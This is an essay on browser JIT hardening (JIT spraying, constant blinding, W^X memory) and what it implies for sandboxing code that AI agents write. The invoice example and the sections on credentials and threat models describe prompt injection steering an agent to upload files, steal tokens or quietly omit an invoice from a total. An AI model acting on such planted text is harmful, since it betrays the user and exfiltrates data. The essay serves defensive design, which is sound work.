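# Lessons from browser JIT hardening for running code written by AI models

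## Code generated at runtime, by browsers and by AI agents

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns a program into machine code while the program is running. The major web browsers all contain one because people expect the JavaScript programs in web pages to run fast. This is risky because strangers write those pages, a few of them criminals or spies, and the compiler turns whatever they send into instructions that the processor executes directly. JIT hardening refers to the measures that browser engineers have used for more than fifteen years to try to keep a hostile page or a compiler mistake from doing damage.

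AI agents are in a similar situation. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, and one common tool lets the model write a program and run it immediately, often without anyone reading it first. Strangers can influence these programs too, because agents read web pages, e-mails and documents before writing them. Agent developers, like browser engineers, therefore need a safe way to run unvetted code on a machine that holds things worth stealing. How well browser defenses work for agents depends on the details of both cases.

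### How a JavaScript engine makes code fast

A browser runs JavaScript in its engine, which is V8 in Chrome, SpiderMonkey in Firefox, and JavaScriptCore in Safari. The engine first translates the page's source text into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and an interpreter carries these out one by one. Interpretation starts immediately but runs slowly, and JavaScript's lack of declared variable types makes it slower still. WebKit's *Speculation in JavaScriptCore*, a 2020 explanation of Safari's engine, uses the example "a + b". Depending on what the variables hold, the plus sign may mean adding two 32-bit integers, adding two floating-point numbers, joining two strings, or calling the page's own functions, which can change anything else in the program. A compiler that has to allow for all of these every time produces inefficient code.

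Engines get around this by speculating. While the interpreter runs, it records which types each operation has handled, a record called type feedback. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes what happens next. Once a function has run often enough to count as "hot", the compiler emits machine code for the types seen so far, preceded by guards, short checks that the values still have those types. If an addition has only ever handled small integers, the machine code consists of a check on each operand, one integer addition and a check for overflow. When a guard fails, the engine deoptimises, which means it rebuilds the interpreter's state from the processor's registers and resumes in the interpreter at the same point in the program. A wrong guess therefore only slows the program down, provided that every guard the code needs is present.

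Compiling also takes time, so each engine has several compilers arranged in tiers, from quick and crude to slow and thorough. Safari has an interpreter and three compilers. A function gets 15 points for each call and one for each pass through a loop. It moves to the first compiler at about 500 points, the second at 1,000 and the third at 100,000, before adjustments for factors such as its size. By WebKit's informal estimate, an average bytecode instruction takes 3.97 nanoseconds in the interpreter and 1.71, 0.35 and 0.23 nanoseconds in code from the three compilers. Chrome's engine, V8, has the same number of tiers. V8's *Maglev* reports that the middle compiler, Maglev, compiles code about ten times slower than the one below it and ten times faster than the one above. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) counts nine separate execution engines inside SpiderMonkey, including those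 for regular expressions and for WebAssembly, a low-level code format for the web. A mistake in any of the nine can put the whole browser at risk.

### Why a logic error becomes memory corruption

Guards take time, so optimising compilers drop the ones their analysis shows are redundant. Suppose a program adds 42 to a variable x and later adds 100 to it, with x unchanged in between. The first addition needs a check that x is an integer, but the compiler can safely omit the check for the second because execution reaches it only if the first check passed. A good part of the speed of modern JavaScript comes from removing redundant checks in this way.

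The compiler treats array accesses the same way. JavaScript does not let a program read or write past the end of an array, so the machine code must compare the index with the array's length before each access. When a script calculates an index i and reads that element of a ten-number array, the compiler's range analysis works out the smallest and largest values i can have. If they are 0 and 9, the comparison can never fail, so the compiler leaves it out.

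If the compiler makes an arithmetic mistake in its range analysis, i could really be 12 for some unusual input. The compiler has already removed the comparison that would have caught this. The machine code multiplies 12 by the size of an element, adds the address where the array starts, and reads the memory there, which may be part of a different object. If the access is a write, it overwrites that object. This is memory corruption, a fault that lets a program read or write memory it should not reach.

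Rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not solve the problem, because the bad memory access happens in the code the compiler generates, not in the compiler. Engineers on the V8 team explained this in 2024 with an invented array function that converts each element to a number before overwriting it. The conversion can call a function written by the page's author, and that function can shrink the array partway through the loop, so that the next write lands outside it. If a programmer had written the loop by hand in Rust, the language would probably have prevented the bad write. But if a JIT compiler generates the loop after wrongly treating the conversion as harmless, the loop never passes through the Rust compiler. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (Groß, 2024) presents the same point as a stack of layers. In a typical application, the attacker controls only the data and a trustworthy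 compiler in the layer below can guarantee memory safety, but in a JavaScript engine the attacker's input goes straight into the compiler.

*When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. It covers 241 serious vulnerabilities in four engines from 2017 to 2024 and traces the 75 that had a working demonstration or a published exploit. In 32 of these, the fault corrupted memory directly. In the other 43, an error first passed through several stages of the engine. In 16 of those 43 (37%), a wrong range led the compiler to remove a bounds check, and in another 12 the compiler removed a type check. The sample leans towards severe, well-documented bugs, and 73 of the 241 come from ChakraCore, an engine Microsoft has since dropped from its browser, so the percentages are a better guide to past exploits than to current engines.

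In February 2019, V8's engineers responded to the bounds-check exploits by changing the compiler to keep the checks. According to Project Zero (2021), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, a failed check now aborts the program, so an attacker can at most cause a crash. But Ma and colleagues found that attackers had regained out-of-bounds access by November 2019, using wrong ranges to produce an incorrect array length.

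Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft's Enhanced Security Mode turn the JIT compiler off altogether for people who expect to be targets. This makes JavaScript much slower, since SpiderMonkey's compilers speed it up by 3.5 to 7 times. Sharma and colleagues report that 5 of the 12 exploits in Chrome's engine in 2025 would still have worked with the JIT off, because the faults were elsewhere in the engine.

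### From an engine bug to the whole machine

Memory corruption in the engine does not yet give an attacker the computer. Browsers display pages in a renderer process, to which the operating system grants very few rights, and this restriction is an example of a sandbox, meaning any mechanism that limits what the code inside it can reach. A full attack has to get through several stages, which Groß lays out in order:

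1. A bug in the engine gives the attacker some limited memory corruption.
2. The attacker widens this into the ability to read and write any memory in the renderer process, typically by altering an object that records where a buffer lies and how long it is.
3. With that ability the attacker diverts the program's execution and runs code of their own choice inside the renderer.
4. A separate bug in the sandbox around the renderer lets this code out into the rest of the system.

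Attackers have used chains of this kind. GitHub's *Getting RCE in Chrome with incorrect side effect in the JIT compiler* (2023) cites one, caught by Google's Threat Analysis Group, that combined bugs in the renderer, Chrome's sandbox and the operating system's kernel. Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in use between 2021 and 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, and the V8 team says 60% of them began in V8. Chrome has since added another barrier, the V8 Sandbox, which sits between the first two stages of such a chain and confines corruption to the engine's own region of memory.

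Two older and more general protections make the third stage harder. Operating systems divide memory into pages and give each page separate permissions to read, write and execute. Non-executable data memory withholds the execute permission from pages that hold data. An attacker can still plant machine instructions inside a string or an image, but trying to run them there crashes the program. Address randomisation places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who overwrites a pointer does not know where to aim it. This protection is much weaker against an attacker who can already read memory and find the addresses there.

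A JIT compiler is hard to combine with the first of these protections, because it must write bytes into memory as data and then execute them. Ebner's small engine copies the new code into a writable page, then switches the page to executable before running it.

### How an agent writes and runs code

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that passes it input and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the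 model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request. When the tool call contains a program, the loop consists of reading some material, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again.

The code runs in a sandbox, but the sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox only to the built-in tool for shell commands, and that tools the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose shell commands are tightly restricted can therefore still have unrestricted access through another tool.

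The remaining part is the credentials, the passwords and access tokens an agent uses to reach a code repository or a mailbox. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, describes an early design that kept the harness, the credentials and the model's code in one container. To get the tokens, an attacker only had to persuade the model to look around its own environment, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Tokens with narrower rights would have helped, but Anthropic's engineers distrusted that fix because it assumes there are things a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. Instead, they moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. When the model needs an outside service, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call.

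The persuasion in that scenario is prompt injection, which is text planted in material that an agent reads, meant to change what the agent does. The agent's loop puts command output into the same prompt as the user's request, including anything a stranger wrote in the file or web page that the command displayed. Codex labels the items in the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should have. This is much weaker protection than a memory permission, because the model is only supposed to respect the weighting, while the processor enforces the permission.

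A JIT compiler and a language model both turn input from strangers into code, and a translation error in either can give an attacker control. But for the compiler, we can state exactly what an error is. Ebner has a machine-checked proof that, in a formal model of a Linux process, his engine never crashes on any input, and the proof covers all the machine code its compiler can ever generate. The engine handles only a subset of JavaScript, and the proof took 485,000 lines for 6,500 lines of C. It is hard to see what the equivalent theorem about a language model would state, because a request in English does not determine which programs are acceptable answers.

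### The two threat models

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can already do, and what they are after. For the two cases it looks like this:

| | Browser running a web page | Agent running code it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | The page's author writes JavaScript, and the JIT compiler turns it into machine code | The model, for example as a Python script or a shell command |
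| Who may be hostile | The page's author | Whoever planted text that the agent reads; the user; the author of a software package that the code loads; the model itself |
| What the defence trusts | The operating system and the browser's privileged main process; in older designs, the engine as well | The harness, the sandbox and the operating system beneath them |
| What needs protection | The user's files, the rest of the machine, and data belonging to other sites | Files outside the task, credentials, services on the network, and the correctness of the work |

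Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, lists most of the threats in the agent's case: prompt injection, harmful packages, compromised scripts and tricked users. The model belongs on the list too, because even without an outsider's involvement it may misunderstand its task or pursue something its operator does not want.

The most important difference is how much the code can do without exploiting a bug. JavaScript on a web page cannot open arbitrary files on the user's disk, so an attacker who wants those files looks for an engine bug. A Python script can normally open files and network connections with all the rights of the account that runs it. Someone who can steer an agent may therefore not need to corrupt memory. Browser defences that restrict what a process can reach clearly help against such an attacker, while defences against memory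 corruption matter only if the attack exploits a bug in the sandbox or the software around it.

### An example: totalling the invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to total a folder of forty invoices. The agent opens two or three to see their layout, writes and runs a short script that adds up the amounts from all the files, and reports the sum. One invoice contains a line of small print, meant for AI systems, with instructions unrelated to the bill. The line reaches the model if the agent opens that invoice, or if the script fails to process the file and prints its text in an error message.

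The script needs to read one folder and doesn't need network access. If the model acts on the planted line, the next version of the script might send the invoices to an outside address or search the disk for passwords. A sandbox that grants only what the task requires would stop both. Claude Code's default settings, as Anthropic documented them in May 2026, come close to this for network access, since commands can reach only domains that the user or an administrator has approved. The defaults are looser for files, because commands can write only inside the working folder but can read almost the whole computer unless the user forbids it.

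Anthropic warns that network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out anything it can read, such as keys for logging in to other machines. Without file limits, it can tamper with the system to regain network access.

An attacker could also use the planted line to request a much smaller change, such as leaving one supplier's invoice out of the sum. The resulting script would print the wrong total while reading one folder, opening no connection, and staying within all the sandbox's limits.

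## JIT spraying and randomised compiler output

In the invoice example, a stranger's text passes through a trusted program and affects the code that comes out. Browser engineers met a version of this problem in 2010, when Blazakis's *Interpreter Exploitation* described an attack called JIT spraying. In this attack, even a compiler with no bugs translates a harmless-looking script into machine code that contains instructions the attacker chose.

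### How a harmless script carries hidden instructions

Programs contain constants, such as the 42 in "x + 42". A compiler usually copies a constant into the machine instruction that uses it, so the author of a script chooses some of the bytes in executable memory. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. The same bytes can therefore form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading, just as "together" read from its third letter gives "get her".

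A script that combines a long list of constants compiles to a long run of instructions, each carrying one constant. If execution enters this run at the wrong byte, the processor treats the constants as instructions. Lian, Shacham and Savage pointed out in *Too LeJIT to Quit* (2015) that the attacker controls four of every five bytes in Blazakis's version of the attack.

JIT spraying gets past both non-executable data memory and address randomisation. The compiler itself puts the attacker's bytes in executable memory. The attacker "sprays" memory by making the compiler produce several hundred megabytes of copies, so that a jump to a guessed address has a fair chance of hitting one. Each copy starts with a long stretch of instructions that do nothing, so the jump doesn't have to be exact.

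Blazakis demonstrated the attack on Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in then installed on 99% of computers with a browser, and also found a way to avoid guessing memory addresses. Flash's dictionary object listed its entries in an order that depended partly on their addresses, so a script could work out an object's address from its position in the list, without corrupting any memory. This took five to ten minutes, a long time to keep someone on a web page.

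JIT spraying gives an attacker a place to divert execution to. A correct program never jumps into the middle of an instruction, so the attacker also needs a separate bug that diverts execution there.

### Blinding, padding and placement

The attack relies on the compiler always producing the same bytes from the same script. Constant blinding changes the bytes that encode a constant but keeps its value. It uses XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original number.

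Suppose a script contains the constant 0x12345678, where "0x" marks a number written in base 16. The compiler picks a random key, say 0xA5A5A5A5, and calculates:

0x12345678 XOR 0xA5A5A5A5 = 0xB791F3DD

The compiler XORs the constant 0x12345678 with a random 32-bit key and writes the result, 0xB791F3DD, into the machine code. At run time, one instruction loads this number and a second XORs it with the same key to restore the original constant. The script still gets the right number, but the bytes the script's author chose never appear in executable memory. To control the bytes that do appear, an attacker would have to guess the key in advance, with a chance of about one in 4.3 billion. If every constant has its own key, the attacker has to guess the key for each constant they want to control, and the probabilities multiply.

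*At basic support for constant blinding to the JIT* (Hunt, 2012) added the technique to Safari's engine in March 2012, and Yang (2012) proposed a similar change for V8 that June.

Other defences randomise the code around the constants. Random padding inserts no-op instructions at unpredictable points, which shifts the code after them and can break up a hidden sequence. Random placement leaves a gap of unpredictable size before each piece of compiled code. The compiler can also randomise which registers it uses and where a function keeps its variables on the stack.

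A cruder option is to limit the constants themselves, for example by flagging long runs of instructions that contain large constants. In their 2017 follow-up, *A Call to ARMs*, Lian, Shacham and Savage considered one such detector easy to evade because it looked for a telltale feature of Blazakis's original attack.

### What the defences cost, and what engines left out

For the 2017 paper, the same three researchers built all five randomising defences into Firefox's engine and ran three benchmark suites 100 times on each version. They also estimated how likely different attacks were to succeed against each defence. The last two columns below give these estimates, relative to an undefended engine, for Blazakis's attack and for a new one they had developed against V8 on 32-bit ARM, the processor family used in phones. A negative slowdown means the engine ran faster.

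| Defence | Slowdown, x86-64 | Slowdown, 32-bit ARM | Growth in code size (x86-64 / ARM) | Blazakis's attack | Attack on V8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant blinding | 1.39% | 3.99% | 0.4% / 1.6% | practically 0% | 100% |
| Random padding | 0.92% | 1.59% | 2.7% / 12.6% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Random placement | −1.15% | 0.34% | 2.4% / 2.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Shuffled registers | −1.06% | 0.78% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 93% | 0.9% |
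| Shuffled stack | −0.52% | −1.06% | 2.8% / 1.3% | 100% | 6.3% |
| All five | 4.56% | 4.88% | 8.6% / 18.2% | not estimated | not estimated |

Constant blinding stops Blazakis's attack almost completely but does nothing against the attack on V8, which uses ordinary instructions that the compiler emitted on purpose and so needs neither hidden constants nor a jump into the middle of an instruction. Random placement works better against the V8 attack than against Blazakis's, so Lian and colleagues recommended using all five defences together. Their attack on V8 was a proof of concept that relied on a bug they had added to V8 themselves to divert execution.

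None of the major engines came close to the full set in 2017:

- **Safari** blinded eligible constants only one time in 64. This may be enough to break up the long chains of constants needed on x86, but Lian and colleagues had already shown an attack on ARM that needed very few.
- **Chrome** blinded only constants above 131,071, only in two kinds of operation, and only on x86 processors. The researchers concluded that this would not have stopped even Blazakis's original attack.
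- **Internet Explorer** blinded every constant above 65,535, but other researchers had built useful instructions out of smaller ones.
- **Firefox** had no effective defence against this kind of attack, although it was ahead of the others in protecting compiled code from being overwritten.

Browser makers competed on benchmark scores, so they mostly accepted only defences that had almost no effect on speed. But if a defence is only partial, an attacker can try again. In *Land JIT Hardening Constant Blinding*, a proposal on Mozilla's bug tracker, Ritter explained that if Firefox blinded only half of all constants, an attacker would emit 10 or 20 copies of each one and use a copy that came out unblinded.

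In Ritter's own measurements, Firefox benchmarks slowed by less than 2%, and usually by less than 1%, as long as the compiler skipped small constants. But the patch covered only one of the many ways a constant can get into machine code, and a colleague expected a larger slowdown from the full version.

Mozilla eventually dropped the proposal for a different reason. According to the closing comment, blinding is insufficient because attackers can use the generated code itself instead of constants, as the 2017 attack on V8 did, and Mozilla had chosen to make the code's location unpredictable. Another comment in the thread reports that V8 lost its blinding when Google removed the older compiler that contained it. *Only CPU(X86_64) should do constant blinding* (Lam, 2023) restricted Safari's version to x86-64, on the grounds that blinding is irrelevant for processors whose instructions have a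 fixed alignment.

All of these defences are also weaker against an attacker who can read memory, who can keep spraying and inspecting the results until a useful copy turns up. Lian and colleagues accepted this but argued that the defences still help because they force the attacker to find a memory leak as well. This argument was stronger for the blind attacks of 2010 than for modern browser exploits, which usually gain the ability to read and write the renderer's memory before they try to run code. One of Ritter's reviewers asked why an attacker with that much access wouldn't overwrite the compiler's output while it was still in a writable buffer. That is a problem for write-or-execute protection rather than for blinding.

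### The same problem in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel also has a JIT compiler, which compiles BPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel for jobs such as filtering network packets. A BPF program must pass a verifier before it can run. *Randomization can’t stop BPF JIT spray* explains that the verifier examines every branch for faults such as out-of-bounds jumps. This check doesn't prevent JIT spraying, because the verifier examines the program as written, and in that form it is harmless.

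After a researcher published a spraying attack on BPF in 2012, kernel developers made the compiled code read-only, started it at a random position in a memory page, and filled the rest with trap instructions. Borkmann's *bpf* (2016), the patch that added constant blinding, explains that this wasn't enough because a long program runs over into the next page, and the code at the start of that page is again at a predictable position. Across 296 test cases, blinded code ran 8% slower than ordinary compiled code, while the interpreter was 55% slower. Borkmann left blinding off by default, with settings to apply it to unprivileged users only or to everyone. By March 2026, the BPF compilers for all processor types supported blinding, according to Xu's *bpf* (2026), a proposal to reorganise this code.

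Borkmann noted that an attacker still needed another kernel bug to jump into the sprayed code. Recent work gets around this by exploiting the way processors predict where a jump will lead and start executing there early. The kernel reuses the memory of old BPF programs for new ones. According to *CVE-2026-64508 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a jump into a new program can follow a prediction left over from the old one. A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026) reports that researchers used this in September 2026 to recover the hash of the administrator's password from an Intel Linux system within minutes.

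The fix clears the processor's predictions before the kernel reuses the memory. In July, Gupta (2026) announced versions for kernels back to 6.1 in *Backports available*, but the patches do not apply directly to 5.15 and older. Red Hat issued updates in October and November. The flaw could also affect AI agents, whose scripts often run as unprivileged Linux users, if their sandbox lets them load BPF programs.

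### Is prompt injection the same kind of attack?

Prompt injection resembles JIT spraying. In both, an attacker supplies input that a trusted generator turns into code, which then runs with rights the attacker doesn't have. The attacker doesn't need to break into the generator. Both systems grant rights based on what produced the code. Memory is executable because the compiler filled it, and a script can read a bookkeeper's files because the bookkeeper's agent wrote it.

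The main difference is that a correct compiler preserves the meaning of its source. Blazakis's script, run normally, calculates a number. It does harm only if another bug makes the processor decode the same compiled bytes as different instructions, which correspond to nothing in the source. Blinding works because the engine can change the bytes as long as the script still calculates the same number.

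Unlike a JIT compiler, a language model is not required to preserve the meaning of its input. If a bookkeeper asks for a total, a line planted in an invoice may lead the model to write a script that uploads the whole folder. The script does its damage when Python runs it normally from the first line, whereas JIT spraying depends on the processor starting partway through an instruction.

Constant blinding wouldn't stop the upload script from sending the invoices to the outside address. The address is a constant, so the blinded script would store it in scrambled form, restore it at run time and send the invoices to the same place. Padding the script or loading it at a random address wouldn't help either, because the script's plain meaning is harmful and any change that keeps that meaning also keeps the harm.

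Unpredictable model output doesn't give much protection either. JIT spraying needs the compiler to produce particular bytes, so varying them can stop the attack. A model may well write a different script each time it gets the same request, but any working upload script will do for the attacker. The variation might make some attempts fail, and the attacker can respond by planting the line in more invoices.

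A filter that searches an agent's scripts for suspicious text is similar to the detectors that looked for runs of large constants. It takes little compute and could catch careless attacks. But attackers can evade both, because there are many ways to write a program that does the same thing.

A generator's output is no more trustworthy than its input, and this rule does carry over to code written by AI models. Engine developers had treated compiled code as their own, although strangers had chosen part of its contents. An agent's developers would make the same mistake if they trusted a script because their own model wrote it. Once the agent has opened a supplier's invoice, its next script deserves no more trust than one sent by the supplier.

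The rule only sets an upper limit, since compilers and models also make mistakes. To catch compiler mistakes, some sandboxes check the compiled machine code against fixed rules before running it. For the invoice script, the harness can track which outside material has entered the prompt and set the script's permissions to match, without judging whether the code looks harmful.

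## Write-or-execute memory protection in browser engines

If compiled code sits in memory that is both writable and executable, an attacker who can write to the renderer's memory can overwrite the code with other instructions and wait for the browser to run them, without having to hide instructions inside constants. Write-or-execute protection, or W^X ("write xor execute"), allows a memory page to be writable or executable but never both. Operating systems applied this rule to ordinary programs while most browser engines were still exempt. Firefox adopted it for compiled JavaScript in 2016 and dropped it on most computers in 2023.

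### Why engines kept their code writable

An ordinary program's machine code stays the same after loading, so the operating system can make it read-only. A JIT compiler adds new code whenever a function starts running frequently, and the engine also edits code it has already produced.

Many of these edits come from inline caching. When a script reads a property such as "invoice.total", the engine has to find where that object stores its total. An inline cache keeps the answer as a short piece of machine code that checks whether the object has the same layout as last time and, if so, reads from the known position. If the layout differs, the engine may have to patch the code. *JITScope* (Zhang, Niknami and colleagues, 2015) points out that the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, can also modify compiled code.

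If memory is both writable and executable, editing JIT-compiled code there has no more overhead than any other write. De Mooij wrote in *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox* that almost all JIT compilers, including Firefox's, used such memory at the time.

This also weakened other defences. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who can overwrite compiled code can remove any security checks the compiler put there. Constant blinding has the same problem, since the attacker can replace the blinded code.

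### How Firefox 46 switched pages

For Firefox 46, de Mooij, an engineer on the browser's JavaScript engine, made every page of compiled code executable and read-only by default. To add or patch code, the engine goes through three steps:

1. It asks the operating system to make the affected pages writable, which also makes them non-executable.
2. It writes the new instructions.
3. It asks the operating system to make the pages executable and read-only again. A helper object does this automatically at the end of the editing code, so a programmer can't forget it.

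Each switch between writable and executable memory requires a call to the operating system, which takes much longer than a simple write. De Mooij therefore spent some weeks removing unnecessary switches before turning the protection on. With it on, the Kraken and Octane benchmarks ran less than 1% slower. SunSpider, an older benchmark, slowed by less than 3% on Windows and Linux and less than 4% on OS X, where the call takes longer. Most SunSpider tests finish in a few milliseconds, so any extra compilation time shows up in the result.

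The overhead was low partly because of how the engine already worked. Most functions on the web run fewer than about ten times, so Firefox never compiled them. Its first compiler also kept most inline caches in separate pieces of code that the main code reached through a pointer. Firefox added a cache by changing the pointer, which is data, so the main code could stay read-only.

De Mooij also expected the protection to help with ordinary bugs. Some crash reports looked as if a fault elsewhere in the browser had damaged compiled code. With read-only code, the browser crashes at the faulty write instead of running damaged instructions later.

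### The window while a page is writable

Page switching is vulnerable because ordinary page permissions apply to a whole process, and a browser process runs several threads (separate streams of execution that share the same memory). When one thread makes a page writable to install new code, every other thread can write to it too. An attacker who controls a write on another thread can change the code before the engine makes the page executable.

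Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues built their own version of W^X for Firefox, which made only the page it needed writable and removed write access immediately after the write. They considered the remaining window very difficult to exploit. V8's account of its work on control-flow integrity, a set of checks that keep execution on permitted paths, describes switching page permissions as "inherently racy". The reason given is that defenders have to assume an attacker can write from a second thread at any time. That assumption seems safer for a browser. A web page can run scripts on background threads and strongly influence how often the engine compiles, so an attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again.

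Even if the window were closed, an attacker could still alter new code in the compiler's buffer, as Ritter's reviewer pointed out. The engine itself would then copy the altered code into executable memory, without any page ever being writable and executable at the same time. V8's engineers considered protecting the buffer, but then they would also have to protect the pointer to it.

### One page at two addresses

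Dual mapping avoids switching a page between writable and executable. The operating system maps each virtual address a program uses to physical memory, and it can map two virtual addresses to the same physical page, one writable and one executable. The engine writes code through the first address and runs it through the second, with no system call in between.

Dual mapping inside one process keeps the code writable through a second address at all times. An attacker who finds that address can change the code at any time, not just during a brief period when writing is allowed. The protection therefore depends on keeping the address secret, and many browser exploits can read memory, which could reveal it.

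Gallucci's *Executable-Only (XO) memory protections* describes how Apple hid the address of WebKit's writable JIT memory in 2016. WebKit put the address inside a small copying routine and placed the routine in memory that the processor could execute but no code could read. The engine could call the routine to install code without having access to the address. Apple later added hardware protections to this scheme.

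De Mooij argued that dual mapping is safe only if the writable address belongs to a separate process. Developers had written dual-mapping patches for Firefox in 2010, but Mozilla never adopted them. Using two processes would have added complexity and the overhead of passing code between them. Microsoft later accepted that overhead in Edge, where it banned new executable memory in the process that displays the page. The recent Mohabi design for Firefox's engine uses dual mapping as part of a larger sandbox.

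### Permissions for one thread

Newer processors can change a memory permission for a single thread. The compiling thread gets write access to the code while other threads can still only run it, so an attacker on another thread can no longer modify the code while the compiler is writing it.

Macs with Apple silicon, Apple's own processors, require write-or-execute protection. Apple tells JIT developers to request a special region of memory for compiled code and to put the code that writes to it in a callback, a function that the system calls. The system checks that the callback is on a list fixed in advance, makes the region writable and non-executable for the current thread, runs the callback, and then reverses the permissions. If the callback isn't on the list, the program crashes. Apple also tells developers to assume that an attacker controls the data passed to the callback, and to check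 the instructions before writing them to the region.

Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* adds restrictions on how other companies' browser engines switch memory between writable and executable. Developers must build the switch directly into the code that installs compiled functions, because a separate switching function would give attackers a convenient target. Variables used while the memory is writable must not be on the stack, where an attacker might change them.

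Intel and AMD processors have a related feature called memory protection keys. The program labels each page with a key once, and each thread has a register that records what the thread may do with pages under that key. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that V8's compiler thread needs to write code but not run it, while the thread running the script needs to run code but not write it. Their employer, Cloudflare, also uses the keys to help separate different customers' scripts within one process.

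Protection keys are much faster than switching page permissions. Lehmann (2021), in *[wasm] Write-protection of generated code with PKEYs/PKU*, reported that an early, unoptimised version of permission switching made V8 take 3 to 10 times as long to compile WebAssembly. Changing a thread's rights under a key takes about 20 processor cycles, a few billionths of a second.

Keys are also less strict than Apple's system because they can revoke write permission but not execute permission. Comments in V8's source code therefore call the result on Intel processors write protection, and use the term "real" W^X only for Apple silicon. Keys still prevent an attacker's thread from writing to the code, so the difference has limited importance.

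Availability is a bigger limitation. In comments on V8's 2022 plan for control-flow integrity, engineers said that about 20% of Chrome installations on Linux and 1% on ChromeOS supported memory protection keys. Windows, which has most of Chrome's desktop users, and macOS didn't support them at all. One of the plan's developers called the limited support a big drawback but had no alternative that worked without per-thread permissions.

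Neither system protects the buffer where the compiler assembles its code. V8's engineers proposed treating everything in the buffer as untrusted and checking the finished code before copying it into executable memory. The check would reject system calls, jumps to arbitrary places and instructions that change the thread's own permissions. It would still let the code corrupt memory, because an attacker at this stage can already do that. Preliminary tests found no slowdown in two browser benchmarks. But engineers who had written similar checkers for Native Client, an older Google sandbox, warned that reading hostile machine code correctly is very difficult. Comments in a version of V8's source from 2025 or earlier listed this validation as not implemented.

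### Mozilla's reversal in 2023

By 2022, V8's engineers had lost confidence in page switching. In *mmap contention* (2022), Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, complained that V8's many memory operations were delaying servers that ran thousands of customers' scripts in one process. Hannes Payer of the V8 team replied that Cloudflare could turn off write protection for compiled code because its security benefits were "quite small". A colleague added that V8 already planned to drop the WebAssembly version of the protection. Varda then found that JIT compilation wasn't the main cause of the delays, so turning off the protection would have done little to reduce them.

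V8 turned off page switching at some point in the following ten months, for performance reasons and because there were known ways around it. In *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process*, a 2023 entry on Mozilla's bug tracker, de Mooij (posting as jandem) proposed that Firefox do the same in its content (renderer) processes. The protection de Mooij had introduced now added a fair amount of overhead on page loads and on Speedometer 3, a benchmark that imitates web applications.

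This differs from the overhead of less than 1% that de Mooij measured before Firefox 46, but the two results are compatible because long-running benchmarks spend most of their time in code that is already compiled. Opening a web page involves compiling many functions that may not run for long, so the switches take a larger share of the time, as they did on SunSpider. denispal, in *[Speedometer] NtProtectVirtualMemory is expensive in EmberJS-TodoMVC subtest*, had found that permission changes took 24 milliseconds in one part of an earlier Speedometer, or 5% of the running time. More than half of that time came from Firefox's quickest compiler.

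Mozilla's first attempt to remove the protection crashed Firefox on Apple silicon Macs, because the patch requested memory that was writable and executable at once and the system denied the request. Mozilla withdrew the patch, then reintroduced it with an exception for those Macs.

Because of this false start, Mozilla's automated tests measured speed with the protection off, on again and off again, which gives some extra evidence of how much the protection slows browsing. One Reddit page had a Speed Index, a measure of how quickly content appears (lower is better), of 310 with the protection off. It rose to about 329 when Mozilla withdrew the patch and fell to 312 when the patch returned. Google Slides loaded 6% faster without the protection, in 877 milliseconds instead of 932, and eBay loaded 4% faster. The listed gains from the final version ranged from 2% to 7%, but the average gain was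 probably smaller because Mozilla's alerts cover tests with a noticeable change.

The change shipped in Firefox 116 and removed W^X for most users not on Apple silicon. In the same release, de Mooij strengthened the protection on Apple silicon Macs by moving Firefox from page switching to Apple's per-thread permissions, which *Support MAP_JIT with pthread_jit_write_protect_np on Apple Silicon* describes as a much more efficient form of W^X.

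### What browsers do in 2026

The default settings in Firefox 148's source code, listed in Debian's *StaticPrefList.yaml*, still leave the protection off in content processes except on the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers adopted W^X before Firefox did. Safari relies on the hardware for protection on Apple silicon. On Intel Macs, it had no system protection for compiled code in May 2024 because changing permissions for every edit was too slow, according to Degazio (2024), in *[JSC] Add optional mprotect mode for executable memory on Intel*. Degazio added page switching only as a debugging option and expected it to slow the engine by 10% to 30%.

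| Browser | Apple silicon | Other computers | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Per-thread W^X | Off by default in content processes, except on OpenBSD | 2023 for Apple silicon; 2026 for the default setting |
| Chrome | Per-thread W^X | Write protection where the processor and system support keys; otherwise none | 2025 or earlier |
| Safari | W^X enforced by the hardware | None on Intel Macs | 2026 for Apple silicon; May 2024 for Intel |

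All three browsers have W^X on Apple silicon because the platform requires it. OpenJDK's developers also had to look for a way to support W^X in Java, whose runtime contains a JIT compiler, because the new Macs don't allow memory to be writable and executable at the same time. On other computers, browser makers can choose between this protection and speed, and they have mostly chosen speed. Chrome keeps write protection where memory protection keys keep the overhead low. A mitigation that attackers can bypass seems to last only while it has very little effect on performance or the platform enforces it.

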